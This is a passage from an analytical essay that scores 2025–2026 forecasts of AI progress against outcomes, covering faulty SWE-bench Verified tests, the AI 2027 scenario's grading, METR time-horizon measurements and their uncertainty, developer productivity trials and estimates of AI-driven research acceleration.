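Errors in the starting scores may also explain both misses. The organisers told respondents that the Cybench record was 35%, but Binksmith and colleagues later learned that a US government institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1 model. The starting score on SWE-bench Verified was too high. Binksmith and colleagues say that o3's 71.7% was the best of five attempts, while the survey's rules allowed only one, so the correct record at the end of December was 62%.

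As a rough check, suppose respondents had expected the same gains but started from the correct scores. The median forecast for Cybench would have been 72%, halving the error. For SWE-bench Verified, adding the expected gain of about 16 points to o3's score would have given a forecast of about 78%, slightly too low instead of too high. People don't forecast by adding a fixed gain, and the starting score was 55% for those who answered before o3. Still, a wrong starting score, which is unrelated to how people think about agents, could explain much of the difference between the two errors.

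### Faults in SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified also had defects that made its scores hard to predict. For each problem, a model receives a description of a bug and the code as it was before a programmer fixed it. The model then changes the code, and gets credit only if the changed code passes every test in a set the model has not seen.

Epoch AI had based its estimate that 5% to 10% of the problems were faulty partly on the projects' maintainers having accepted all the original fixes. In February 2026 OpenAI, which had published SWE-bench Verified, stopped reporting scores on it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a review of 138 problems that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems, which is 16% of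 the whole benchmark.

Most of the faulty problems had tests that rejected correct solutions. In one case, the tests required a function named "get_annotation", a name that was not in the description. In another, the original programmer had fixed three faults at once, and the tests checked for all three although the description mentioned only one.

Some models have solved some of those 82 problems. If none had, the highest possible score would be about 84%, below the median forecast of 88%. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, and OpenAI found signs that it had memorized the answers. The problems come from public code, which companies also use to train models.

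To see how common this was, OpenAI had one model question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns on each problem. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. Google's model did so for one problem when given only its identification number.

Unfair tests lower the scores and memorised answers raise them, so the 80.9% alone cannot show whether forecasters had overestimated agents' ability. The record soon passed their forecast anyway. LLM Stats, a website that tracks benchmark results, lists a score of 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected partners in April 2026. At that score, the model must have passed at least 50 of the 82 faulty problems. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model argues that memorised answers do not explain the improvement.

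The jump surprised people who had thought progress on the benchmark was over. One commenter on *Claude Mythos System Card Preview* had left an analysis of SWE-bench scores unpublished because it seemed clear that they would level off well below 100%. The survey's median forecast of 88% was too high at the end of 2025 but would have been too low a little over three months later.

Code that fairly passes a benchmark's tests may still be of little use to a software project. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that maintainers would reject roughly half of the solutions that passed the tests, after adjusting for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions. Unlike human programmers, the agents could not revise their work after criticism, so METR does not treat this result as a fixed limit on their ability.

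OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement, but soon withdrew the recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's problems are broken too. The record on the benchmark had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. It could exceed 70% even with about 30% of the problems broken, partly because the tests for some of those problems accept incomplete solutions. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, argues that nobody should publish a ranking without an audit and a separate score on the problems that pass it. This would also help forecasters, because they could then predict the score on the sound problems.

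### The AI 2027 scenario

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of the following few years in which AI takes over coding and then AI research. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the project's staff graded the scenario's numerical predictions for 2025 and estimated that actual progress had been roughly 65% as fast as predicted.

The staff estimated a pace multiplier for each prediction. They then took the mean or median within each category, such as computing power or company revenue, and combined the categories, which gave results from 58% to 66%. Without the categories, the mean multiplier is 75% and the median is 84%. The staff grouped the predictions so that computing power, which was the subject of seven of the 15 and grew mostly on schedule, would not dominate the result.

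For example, suppose seven predictions about computing each have a multiplier of 1, and four other categories contain two predictions each, with multipliers of 0.5. The average over the 15 predictions is 0.73, but the average over the five categories is 0.6. Both averages are valid. Someone who mainly wants to know how capable AI will be has good reason to give computing less weight, but the 65% figure depends on that choice.

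The 65% figure is also weak evidence about agentic benchmarks, because it includes company valuations and an estimate of how much AI speeds up research, which the staff think they may have graded too harshly. Scores on SWE-bench Verified rose much less than the scenario predicted. The forecast was a rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but the best score was 74.5%, about a fifth of the expected gain. METR's time horizons at an 80% success rate grew 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the project's forecasting model that matched the scenario's dates. Compared with the prediction in a graph that the project had published with an error, the same growth was only 0.66 times as fast.

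More basically, the 65% figure may not reflect a bias, because the scenario was faster than its authors' own median expectations. Suppose an unbiased forecaster gives a 30% chance that progress will be at least as fast as in a scenario. Progress will then fall short of the scenario seven times in ten. If the forecaster's median path runs at 70% of the scenario's speed, an actual speed of 65% is a small error. Measuring the authors' bias would require grading their medians, which they did not publish for most of these quantities.

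AI Futures Project staff calculated that, at 65% of the scenario's speed and with slower growth in computing and staff, the rapid final stage would begin in mid-2028. That was earlier than co-author Daniel Kokotajlo's median at the time for the full automation of coding, which was 2029, although he had already moved his estimate later during 2025. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), he moved his median for a similar milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because of results from new models. The grading covered only the period to the end of 2025, so it left out Claude Opus 4.6, one of the three models that contributed to the change. The staff confirmed this cut-off to readers and doubted that including the model would have changed the grade much.

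### A statistical forecast

A forecast can also come from a formula, with no judgement about how hard a test is or what companies will publish. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) predicted scores from little more than models' release dates.

Their method has two steps. They first predict a model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and choose the better one. The site turns these choices into Elo ratings, a system from chess in which the gap between two ratings gives the chance that one player beats the other. Pimpale and colleagues took the models that had the highest rating when they came out and fitted a straight line:

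rating = *a* × release date + *b*

They then used the rating to predict the benchmark score, this time with an S-shaped curve fitted to all the models they had tested:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*p* × rating + *q*)))

The curve is steep in the middle and flat at both ends, so the same improvement in rating adds fewer points as a score nears 100%. For example, suppose *p* is 0.01 and the best model has a rating of 1300 and scores 50%. If the best rating rises by 150 a year, the formula gives 82% after one year and 95% after two. For RE-Bench, where scores can exceed 1, they set the top of the curve at 1.67.

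They chose this method after testing six on older data. Using 38 models, they fitted each method to earlier releases and predicted the best scores among later ones. The typical error was 9.5 percentage points for the method with Elo ratings and 12.5 points for predicting scores directly from the date. A version that replaced Elo with a summary of each model's other benchmark scores had a slightly smaller error, 8.2 points, but its data were often missing. These trials used question-and-answer benchmarks such as MATH and a harder version of MMLU, and some covered only two months. Nobody had shown that the method could predict agentic scores a year ahead.

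Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% on SWE-bench Verified with the researchers' simple tools and 62.2% with the best public software, so the researchers made two forecasts. The low-elicitation forecast, which assumes the simple tools, was 54% on SWE-bench Verified and 55% on Cybench for January 2026. Checking it would require running new models with the same tools. The high-elicitation forecast includes the best published scores, so it can be compared with the survey's outcomes. RE-Bench had only a low-elicitation forecast.

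| Test | Forecast for January 2026 | Best score at the end of 2025 | Signed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (high elicitation) | 87% | 80.9% | −6.1 points |
| Cybench (high elicitation) | 66% | 82% | +16 points |
| RE-Bench (low elicitation) | 0.73 | 1.13 | +0.40 |

The RE-Bench forecast error is large, but it reflects differences in elicitation as well as AI progress. The forecast was based on METR's scores for eight models, which METR had not tried hard to raise. The number of attempts matters a great deal on this test. Testers got the survey's starting score of 0.61 by letting a model try each task 128 times and keeping the best result.

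Pimpale and colleagues also predicted when scores would reach certain levels. They expected 90% on SWE-bench Verified around March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027. Claude Mythos Preview passed that level in April 2026, about a month later than forecast. They expected 90% on Cybench around December 2026, but LLM Stats lists a score of 100% for the same model, at least eight months earlier than forecast and at the early end of their interval. Their date for a score of 1 on RE-Bench was also December 2026, which was about a year too late, but the interval ran from August 2025 to May 2033 and was so wide that the actual date was very likely to fall inside it.

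On both SWE-bench Verified and Cybench, the formula erred in the same direction as the survey's respondents and by almost as much. Respondents had said that Cybench was hard and that companies would hide their scores. The formula included neither assumption, yet its Cybench forecast was still 16 points too low, so those beliefs may explain little of the respondents' 20-point error. The formula also overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified, which weakens the idea that respondents did so because they overrate AI at practical work.

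The two sets of forecasts are not independent, though, since both relied on scores from around the end of 2024. Pimpale and colleagues warned that most of their data came from models built before companies began training models to reason at length, so progress might be faster than they predicted. That fits the results on Cybench and RE-Bench, but not those on SWE-bench Verified, where faulty tests were rejecting correct solutions.

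## Forecasts of how long a task AI can complete

METR's time horizon has no fixed ceiling, unlike a percentage score. It can double from two hours to four and then to eight, as long as METR has tasks long enough to measure it. So a forecast can be too high or too low by a large factor.

### How METR computes a time horizon

METR first measures how long each task takes people by hiring and timing professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who have about five years' experience on average. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so successful attempts of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. If nobody tried the task, or too few people succeeded, METR uses an expert's estimate. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that METR used estimates for 29% of the 228 tasks in the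 suite it introduced in January 2026.

Each AI model then attempts every task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure. METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + exp(−*β* × (ln *h* − ln *t*)))

Here *t* is how long the task takes people. METR fits *h* and *β* to each model's results. The 50% time horizon is *h*, the task length at which the model has a 50% chance of success. The value of *β* determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is *h* × (1/4)^(1/*β*).

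Two models with the same 50% horizon can have different 80% horizons. If both have a 50% horizon of 8 hours, the 80% horizon is 2 hours for a model with a *β* of 1. It is 30 minutes for a model with a *β* of 0.5, because its success rate falls more gradually as tasks get longer. Forecasts of the 50% and 80% horizons are therefore forecasts of different things, although METR takes both from the same curve.

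A time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people, and AI agents usually finish them several times faster. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours may do much better on some two-hour tasks than on others. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, whose 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

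### Forecasts for 2025

*My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) says that some "reasonably compelling" arguments for very fast progress might have meant a 50% horizon of 8 hours by August 2025, more than three times what GPT-5 achieved. Greenblatt did not present 8 hours as the most likely outcome, so the gap is not a clear forecast error. Greenblatt estimated that progress had still sped up, with the horizon doubling every 135 days in 2025, compared with about 185 days in 2024 and 210 over the longer run.

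The other came from a graph of the *AI 2027* forecast, on which each doubling took less time than the last. A commenter on tdo's *tdko's Shortform* (2025) pointed out that the graph's line reached 4 hours at 80% success by the end of 2025, while GPT-5 reached 25 minutes. The record was still below 4 hours in early May 2026. This may be the graph that AI Futures Project published with an error. The scenario was also faster than its authors' median expectations.

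### Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026

When Cotra made her forecasts in January 2026, the record 50% horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes, held by Claude Opus 4.5. The horizon had doubled a little less than twice a year since 2019, and at that rate it would have reached just under 20 hours by the end of 2026. She set her median higher, at 24 hours, because growth might have sped up. Her 20th percentile was about 15 hours and her 80th was about 40.

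In February METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released two and a half months after Opus 4.5. Getting from 4 hours 49 minutes to 24 hours takes 2.3 doublings, and 1.3 of them had apparently come with the new model.

Cotra did not take the 12 hours literally, because METR had few long tasks and had often guessed their lengths. She gave more weight to the results on individual tasks. The suite had 19 software tasks that METR thought would take people more than 8 hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. AI agents had also written a web browser and a compiler, though imperfectly. In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, she guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year on tasks like METR's, if anyone could still measure it.

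On 7 April, before METR had published a measurement for Claude Mythos Preview, Donahue (2026) predicted in *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* that the model's 50% horizon would be about 16 hours. The prediction was based on comparing earlier models' horizons with their combined scores on other tests. METR added the model to its chart on 8 May, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Because the prediction was at the limit of what METR could measure, the result was a poor test of the forecast.

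### The expert panel's forecast

Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, the monthly survey of experts and superforecasters, asked about the 80% horizon. The record was then 1.5 hours. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median end-of-year forecasts of 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview.

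The forecasts by experts and superforecasters match the old trend almost exactly. Starting from 1.5 hours on 20 April and doubling every seven months, that trend reaches about 3.4 hours by the end of December. Some respondents may have extrapolated it without allowing for a model that Anthropic had already announced but METR had not yet measured. As with the first-year MATH forecast, the accuracy of this forecast depended heavily on when a single result came out.

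The panel also forecast when a model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take an expert 8 hours or more. The median year was 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public. Going from 3.4 hours to 8 takes about 1.2 doublings, so the two expert medians imply that each doubling after 2026 would take more than two years. The experts seem to have expected a sharp slowdown, although medians from separate questions may not describe one consistent future.

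### The November 2026 update

METR published a longer set of tasks on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America (2026) reports in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* that some of the new tasks would take people far longer than any in the original suite, and that others are more open-ended. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

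The table treats a working week as 40 hours and assumes that this figure is a 50% horizon, the measure METR usually puts first.

| Forecast for the end of 2026 | Success rate | Starting record | Median or best guess | Later measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, January | 50% | 4 h 49 min | 24 h | About 40 h in November |
| Cotra, February | 50% | About 12 h | Over 100 h | About 40 h in November |
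| Panel experts, April to May | 80% | 1.5 h | 3.4 h | 3 h 6 min in May |
| Panel superforecasters, April to May | 80% | 1.5 h | 3.5 h | 3 h 6 min in May |

Cotra's January median was too low, and the November figure is at about the 80th percentile of her forecast. Her February guess, which she raised after one model surprised her, now looks too high. At the current pace, 40 hours in November would grow to only about 52 by the end of December. However, the February guess was conditional and concerned tasks like those in the old suite, and the new suite has more open-ended tasks.

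The panel's forecasts were probably too low as well. GPT-5's 50% horizon was about five and a half times its 80% horizon, and the ratio for Opus 4.6 was about ten. If the ratio for the latest models is in that range, a 50% horizon of 40 hours implies an 80% horizon of roughly 4 to 7 hours.

METR also added tasks that depend on judgement and can't be marked by a program. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs. According to Faisal, every model had been "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, but Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was "borderline above" it. The researchers still did not consider any of the AI-designed evaluations useful for their own work. In another task, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

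These results cover only a handful of tasks, too few to show how fast models' judgement is improving. They also can't show whether forecasters overestimate AI's judgement, because Cotra's and the panel's horizon forecasts did not cover tasks like these. They do show that a model can complete a week's programming and still be unable to choose and design a useful piece of research.

### A forecast of slowing growth

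In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's horizons in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* and found that its inflection point, where growth begins to slow, had already passed. They also proposed a model in which basic ability and reasoning ability improve at separate rates, and proved that it leads to an inflection point in the near future. They said they wanted to show how fragile the forecasts of exponential growth were, not to offer a rigorous forecast of their own.

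Later measurements are evidence against the first result. On an ordinary S-curve, the inflection point is halfway to the ceiling, so a horizon that has passed it cannot double again. But the record rose from about 5 hours in January to about 40 in November, which is three doublings. If the curve instead describes the logarithm of the horizon, the horizon could still grow much more, but each doubling should take longer than the last. There is no sign of this slowdown, since the doubling time of 3.6 months is about half the long-run figure.

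METR had given a general reason to distrust such S-curve fits. The early part of an S-curve looks exponential, so small differences in the data can lead to very different estimated ceilings, and exponential growth so far doesn't rule out a later ceiling. Ge and colleagues' second argument remains unsettled. Easy improvements to reasoning may run out, but another technique could then drive further growth.

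### How precise the measurements are

These errors can be called a bias only if the measurements are accurate enough to show which forecasts were too low. The suite that METR used for most of 2026 had no task longer than 30 hours, but the 95% interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, more than twice the length of the longest task. A researcher wrote in a METR note on the limits of time horizons that the true horizon of Opus 4.5 could as easily be 3.5 hours as 6.5.

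A few tasks can also change the result a lot. A later METR analysis recalculated the horizons without the public tasks, which make up about 15% of the suite. For most models, the 50% horizon changed by 5% to 10%. For Opus 4.6, it fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because the five RE-Bench tasks were removed. Opus 4.6 always succeeded on one of those tasks, which Opus 4.5 had always failed.

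Anthropic told METR that it had not trained Opus 4.6 on the public tasks, and METR thinks the scores are probably genuine because the model is especially good at this kind of optimisation problem. But the lower figure would have been only about 0.6 doublings above Opus 4.5, close to the growth that the recent trend predicted over two and a half months. Five machine learning tasks accounted for much of the jump in the measured horizon that made Cotra's forecast look outdated in February.

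Horizon estimates also depend on the type of curve fitted to the data. METR's curve implies that a strong model will almost never fail a very short task, but models occasionally do. Those failures flatten the fitted curve, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon. When METR's analyst changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change only improved its results. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than 2 hours.

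When METR tried other reasonable curves, recent models' 50% horizons fell by up to 35% and their 80% horizons rose by up to 100%. The panel forecast that the 80% horizon would rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours in eight months, so the choice of curve could change the 80% horizon nearly as much as the progress the experts expected.

Forecasters also face changes in METR's methods. When METR (2026) enlarged its task suite in January, it re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. Lowering old models' estimates and raising new ones' makes growth look steeper, and the estimated doubling time since 2024 shortened from 109 days to 89. In March, METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, which lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 20%. Cotra's starting figure of 4 hours 49 minutes came from the original suite, and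 the November figure comes from a later one.

The human times are also uncertain. METR's analyst estimated that 80% of single attempts by people fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. When the times are noisy, the longest ones are more likely than others to be overestimates, which would inflate the horizons of the best models. Correcting for this might lower those horizons by about 30%, but the analyst could not rule out anything from no reduction to 60%. The problem may be worse in the new suite, where most of the human times are estimates, according to Faisal.

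ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in the human times through the calculation. A systematic error in those times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, because an error that affects all the models equally does not change the ratios between their horizons. The doubling time could change if METR had used more skilled people on the harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler could not test whether it had.

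Nguyen and Fithian questioned the assumption that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes people. They instead estimated the shape of this relationship from data on 26 AI models, and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

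Nguyen and Fithian tested their method by repeatedly hiding about a fifth of the task families and predicting the results on them. Their estimates were more accurate than those from a version of METR's method on all 12 measures. The largest improvements were for older models, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, so the new method hardly affects the scoring of forecasts for 2026. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but they see no reason why the relationship should stay a straight line for tasks longer than the current ones, and a forecaster who extends the trend assumes that it will.

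### Long software tasks and other work

If the measured time horizon is off by a factor of two, Cotra's January forecast could be too high instead of too low. For example, if the true horizon in November was 20 hours, her median of 24 hours was slightly too high. The growth rate is better evidence of whether her forecast was too low. She implied a fivefold increase over the year, and METR's figures show an increase of about eightfold by November, but that comparison relies on two different task suites.

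The evidence that forecasts were too low is stronger for those that extended the old trend. METR's original 2025 paper extended the long-run trend and projected a horizon of one month, or 167 working hours, in 2030. Starting from the November figure of 40 hours, a doubling time of 3.6 months would put the horizon at one month in mid-2027. Even if the November figure is twice the true horizon and the doubling time returns to seven months, the horizon would reach one month in the second half of 2028. People who expected the long-run trend to continue underestimated progress on long software tasks, while the boldest expectations for 2025 were too high on such tasks.

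Forecasts of much longer horizons may not have a clear meaning. METR does not count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because many people could work on them separately. Cotra suspects that most software projects lasting many months are also bundles of smaller tasks, each taking a few weeks. If so, agents that can reliably do 80 hours of work might manage projects of almost any size by dividing them up, and the measured horizon could jump. She doubts that this would fully work, because planning how to divide a six-month project might take two months.

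METR's researcher agrees that horizons may eventually grow faster than exponentially, but says there is little data on how much faster. In the AI Futures Project's model, changing the assumption about how much faster they grow can move the predicted arrival of an AI that automates coding from 2028 to 2050. The earlier suites also had no tasks that required working with a person over several exchanges, although most months-long human projects involve collaboration.

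Even a perfect forecast of METR's horizon would apply mainly to software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks with clear instructions. METR found similar horizons for mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer through its graphical interface, partly because models interpret images poorly. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) also finds much shorter horizons on AI companies' internal work.

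## Forecasts of real work outside test suites

METR's horizon tasks have clear instructions and, usually, a program that grades the result. Most paid work has neither, so forecasts about it are fewer and harder to score. They include one very clear overprediction.

### A trial with experienced programmers

Between February and June 2025, METR ran a randomised trial to measure how much AI tools speed up experienced programmers, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). The 16 developers worked on large open-source projects to which they had contributed for an average of five years. They listed 246 tasks that they wanted to do anyway, such as fixing bugs and adding features. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task, and the developers recorded how long it took. When AI was allowed, most chose Cursor, an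 AI code editor, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

Before starting, the developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%. METR also asked outside experts, and those in economics predicted a 39% cut and those in machine learning 38%. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. Counting the slowdown as −19% time saved, the errors (actual minus forecast) are −43 percentage points for the developers, −58 for the economists and −57 for the machine learning experts. METR's confidence interval for the slowdown ran from 2% to 39%, so all three forecasts of time saved were too high even if the slowdown was only 2%.

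After finishing, the developers still believed that AI had saved them 20% of their time. Many estimates of AI's usefulness come from asking people how much faster they work, and this result is a good reason to distrust those estimates.

The trial is weaker evidence about forecasts of AI progress. The forecasters were estimating the effect of existing tools, so their error was about current AI rather than the speed of change. All of their forecasts were also about a single result. The developers in the trial knew their code unusually well, which left less for an AI to add.

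METR started a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who brought more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimates that AI cut the time tasks took by 18% for the returning developers and by 4% for the new ones. The intervals run from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase for the returning developers, and from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase for the new ones, so both include the possibility of no effect.

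METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low, because AI's popularity affected who took part and which tasks they submitted. More developers refused to participate because they would have had to do half their tasks without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged others. Between 30% and 50% of participants left out some tasks that they did not want to do without AI. One developer avoided submitting any task that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

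A hypothetical developer has ten tasks that would each take 10 hours without AI. AI doesn't speed up eight of them but cuts the other two to an hour each, saving 18 of the 100 hours. If the developer leaves those two out of the study, METR measures no saving. Recording time also became harder because some developers worked on other things while an agent ran.

The original forecast of a 24% saving was badly wrong for the tools of early 2025. But it is well inside the interval for the ten developers who came back later that year, so the developers may just have predicted the saving several months too early.

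### Forecasts of faster AI research

Much larger forecasts depend on how far AI speeds up AI research. In the *AI 2027* scenario, AI makes software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. At that speed, a company makes as much progress on algorithms in ten weeks as it would in 19 weeks without AI.

In early 2026 AI Futures Project judged that reality was behind the scenario on this measure, mainly because its staff had lowered their estimate of what the uplift had been in early 2025. Their new estimate for the end of 2025 was therefore about the same as their original estimate for the scenario's start. So the verdict compared two estimates, both based on little measurement. The staff cited METR's first trial and a survey in which Anthropic's technical employees gave a median uplift of 2 for coding. The staff thought the survey result implied a much lower uplift for software research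 as a whole, because researchers also have to wait for computing power.

Staff surveys are weak evidence. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that the survey of model use cited in the report gave little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its small sample and the way it framed its questions. AI can also increase the speed of work more than its value. METR (2026) asked about speed and value separately in its own survey of AI use, because people may use AI to quickly do extra tasks that they would not otherwise have thought worth doing.

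Counts of code have a similar weakness. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. METR researcher Kwa (2026) put that figure into several standard economic models, all of which implied that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's output. The calculation assumes that each line of code is as good and as concise as before, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion.

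METR staff then spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, studying internal benchmark scores, computing power and staffing, and interviewing about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can check only part of the argument.

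METR's main result was also 1.9, but it measures something different from the scenario's 1.9. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic keeps its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR divided the index's growth rate since October 2025 by its growth rate between March 2024 and October 2025. If Anthropic's models used to gain 10 points a year, for example, they would now gain 19. The 95% interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8.

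The estimated speedup depends on the method. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that other analyses of the benchmarks give factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models gives 1.4. METR judged overall that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed, but it would not be surprised by a factor near 1.3 or 3. News reports left out most of this detail. For instance, Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic is developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year ago.

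Comparing METR's result with the scenario requires separating AI's contribution from other causes. METR tentatively guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If the growth rate rose from 1 to 1.9, AI supplied about 0.72 of the extra 0.9 by that estimate. Without AI the rate would have been about 1.18, so AI multiplied overall progress by about 1.6 (1.9 / 1.18).

But the scenario's figure covers only software, while scores on the index also rise when a company uses more computing power. If half of the 1.18 came from computing power, software progress would have been 0.59 without AI and 1.31 with it, an uplift of 2.2. METR's central result is therefore consistent with an uplift below or above the forecast of 1.9, even before allowing for the wide range of results from other methods. The scenario was probably not far off, and the verdict that progress was behind it looks less secure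 than it did when published.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) goes further and puts reality several months ahead of the scenario. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) A 1.9 in October does not establish that lead over the scenario's 1.9 in December, because the two figures measure different things.

Mowshowitz reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for 2026, and that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Greenblatt's whole range is below METR's 95% interval, though not below every result from the other methods. If Greenblatt and METR meant the same quantity, Greenblatt, a well-informed forecaster, probably underpredicted it. The comparison concerns the effect of real work, but METR measured that effect by benchmark scores, so it can't show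 that Greenblatt underrated AI at research with unclear goals.

Google's October safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of the company's AI research and development, although AI is automating some components of the work while people remain involved. Google may have reached a different conclusion from Anthropic because it is getting less help from AI, or because it sets a higher bar for what counts as acceleration.

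### Cotra's ten milestones

In January 2026 Cotra also predicted what AI would be able to do in five areas by the end of the year. For each area she chose an easier task that she gave AI about an 80% chance of being able to do and a harder one that she gave it about a 20% chance. Planned Obsolescence gives her scores as of 13 August, which she worked out with help from two AI models.

| Area | Easier task (80%) | Status | Harder task (20%) | Status |
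|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 Olympiad | Met | Write a paper fit for a top journal or conference | Met in spirit |
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Met | Win at Slay the Spire 2 as often as a top player with 50 hours' practice | Not met |
| Designing games | Make a two-hour visual novel as good as the worst on sale | Probably met | Make a long text game that she considers as good as an admired one | Not met |
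| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film with a plot | Close | Make a ten-minute film that could pass for a festival entry | Not met |
| Logistics | Organise a birthday party for about 20 children | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Far from met |

She judged mathematics to be well ahead of her forecast, both kinds of game task a bit ahead, and video and logistics roughly on track. Whether her forecast of a mathematics paper had been met was open to interpretation. AI agents had found computer-checked answers to more than a dozen open questions, but several people told her that agents could not explain the results well enough to write the paper themselves. She counted the forecast as met in spirit because she had been thinking mostly of the mathematics.

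If her probabilities were right, AI should complete about five of the ten tasks by the end of December. In mid-August, about 60% of the way through the period, it had clearly or probably done three, plus the disputed paper. A steady pace would have produced three by then, so the count alone is close to her forecast. Her view that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% early depends heavily on progress in mathematics.

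The wedding is the task most like an ordinary job, but Cotra gave AI only a 20% chance of managing it this year, so it is not a case of overestimating AI in the real world. The party, at 80%, is a better test of overestimation. She thought agents already had every skill it required, but she knew of no case in which one had organised a party from start to finish. Perhaps nobody wants to spend that much on software and computing for a child's birthday. Companies have an obvious incentive to offer AI wedding planning, so she took the absence of such a service as evidence that agents still lack the reliability and judgement for it.

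### Agents inside AI companies

In autumn 2025, OpenAI set a goal of having an "automated research intern" by September 2026. It defined this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) announced in September that the company had reached the goal. This is a rare example of a dated target for real research, though OpenAI both defined the target and measured the result. The company's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

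OpenAI published more figures in November in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). These figures suggest that the intern needs a lot of supervision. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) lists how often agents finished researchers' tasks without human intervention.

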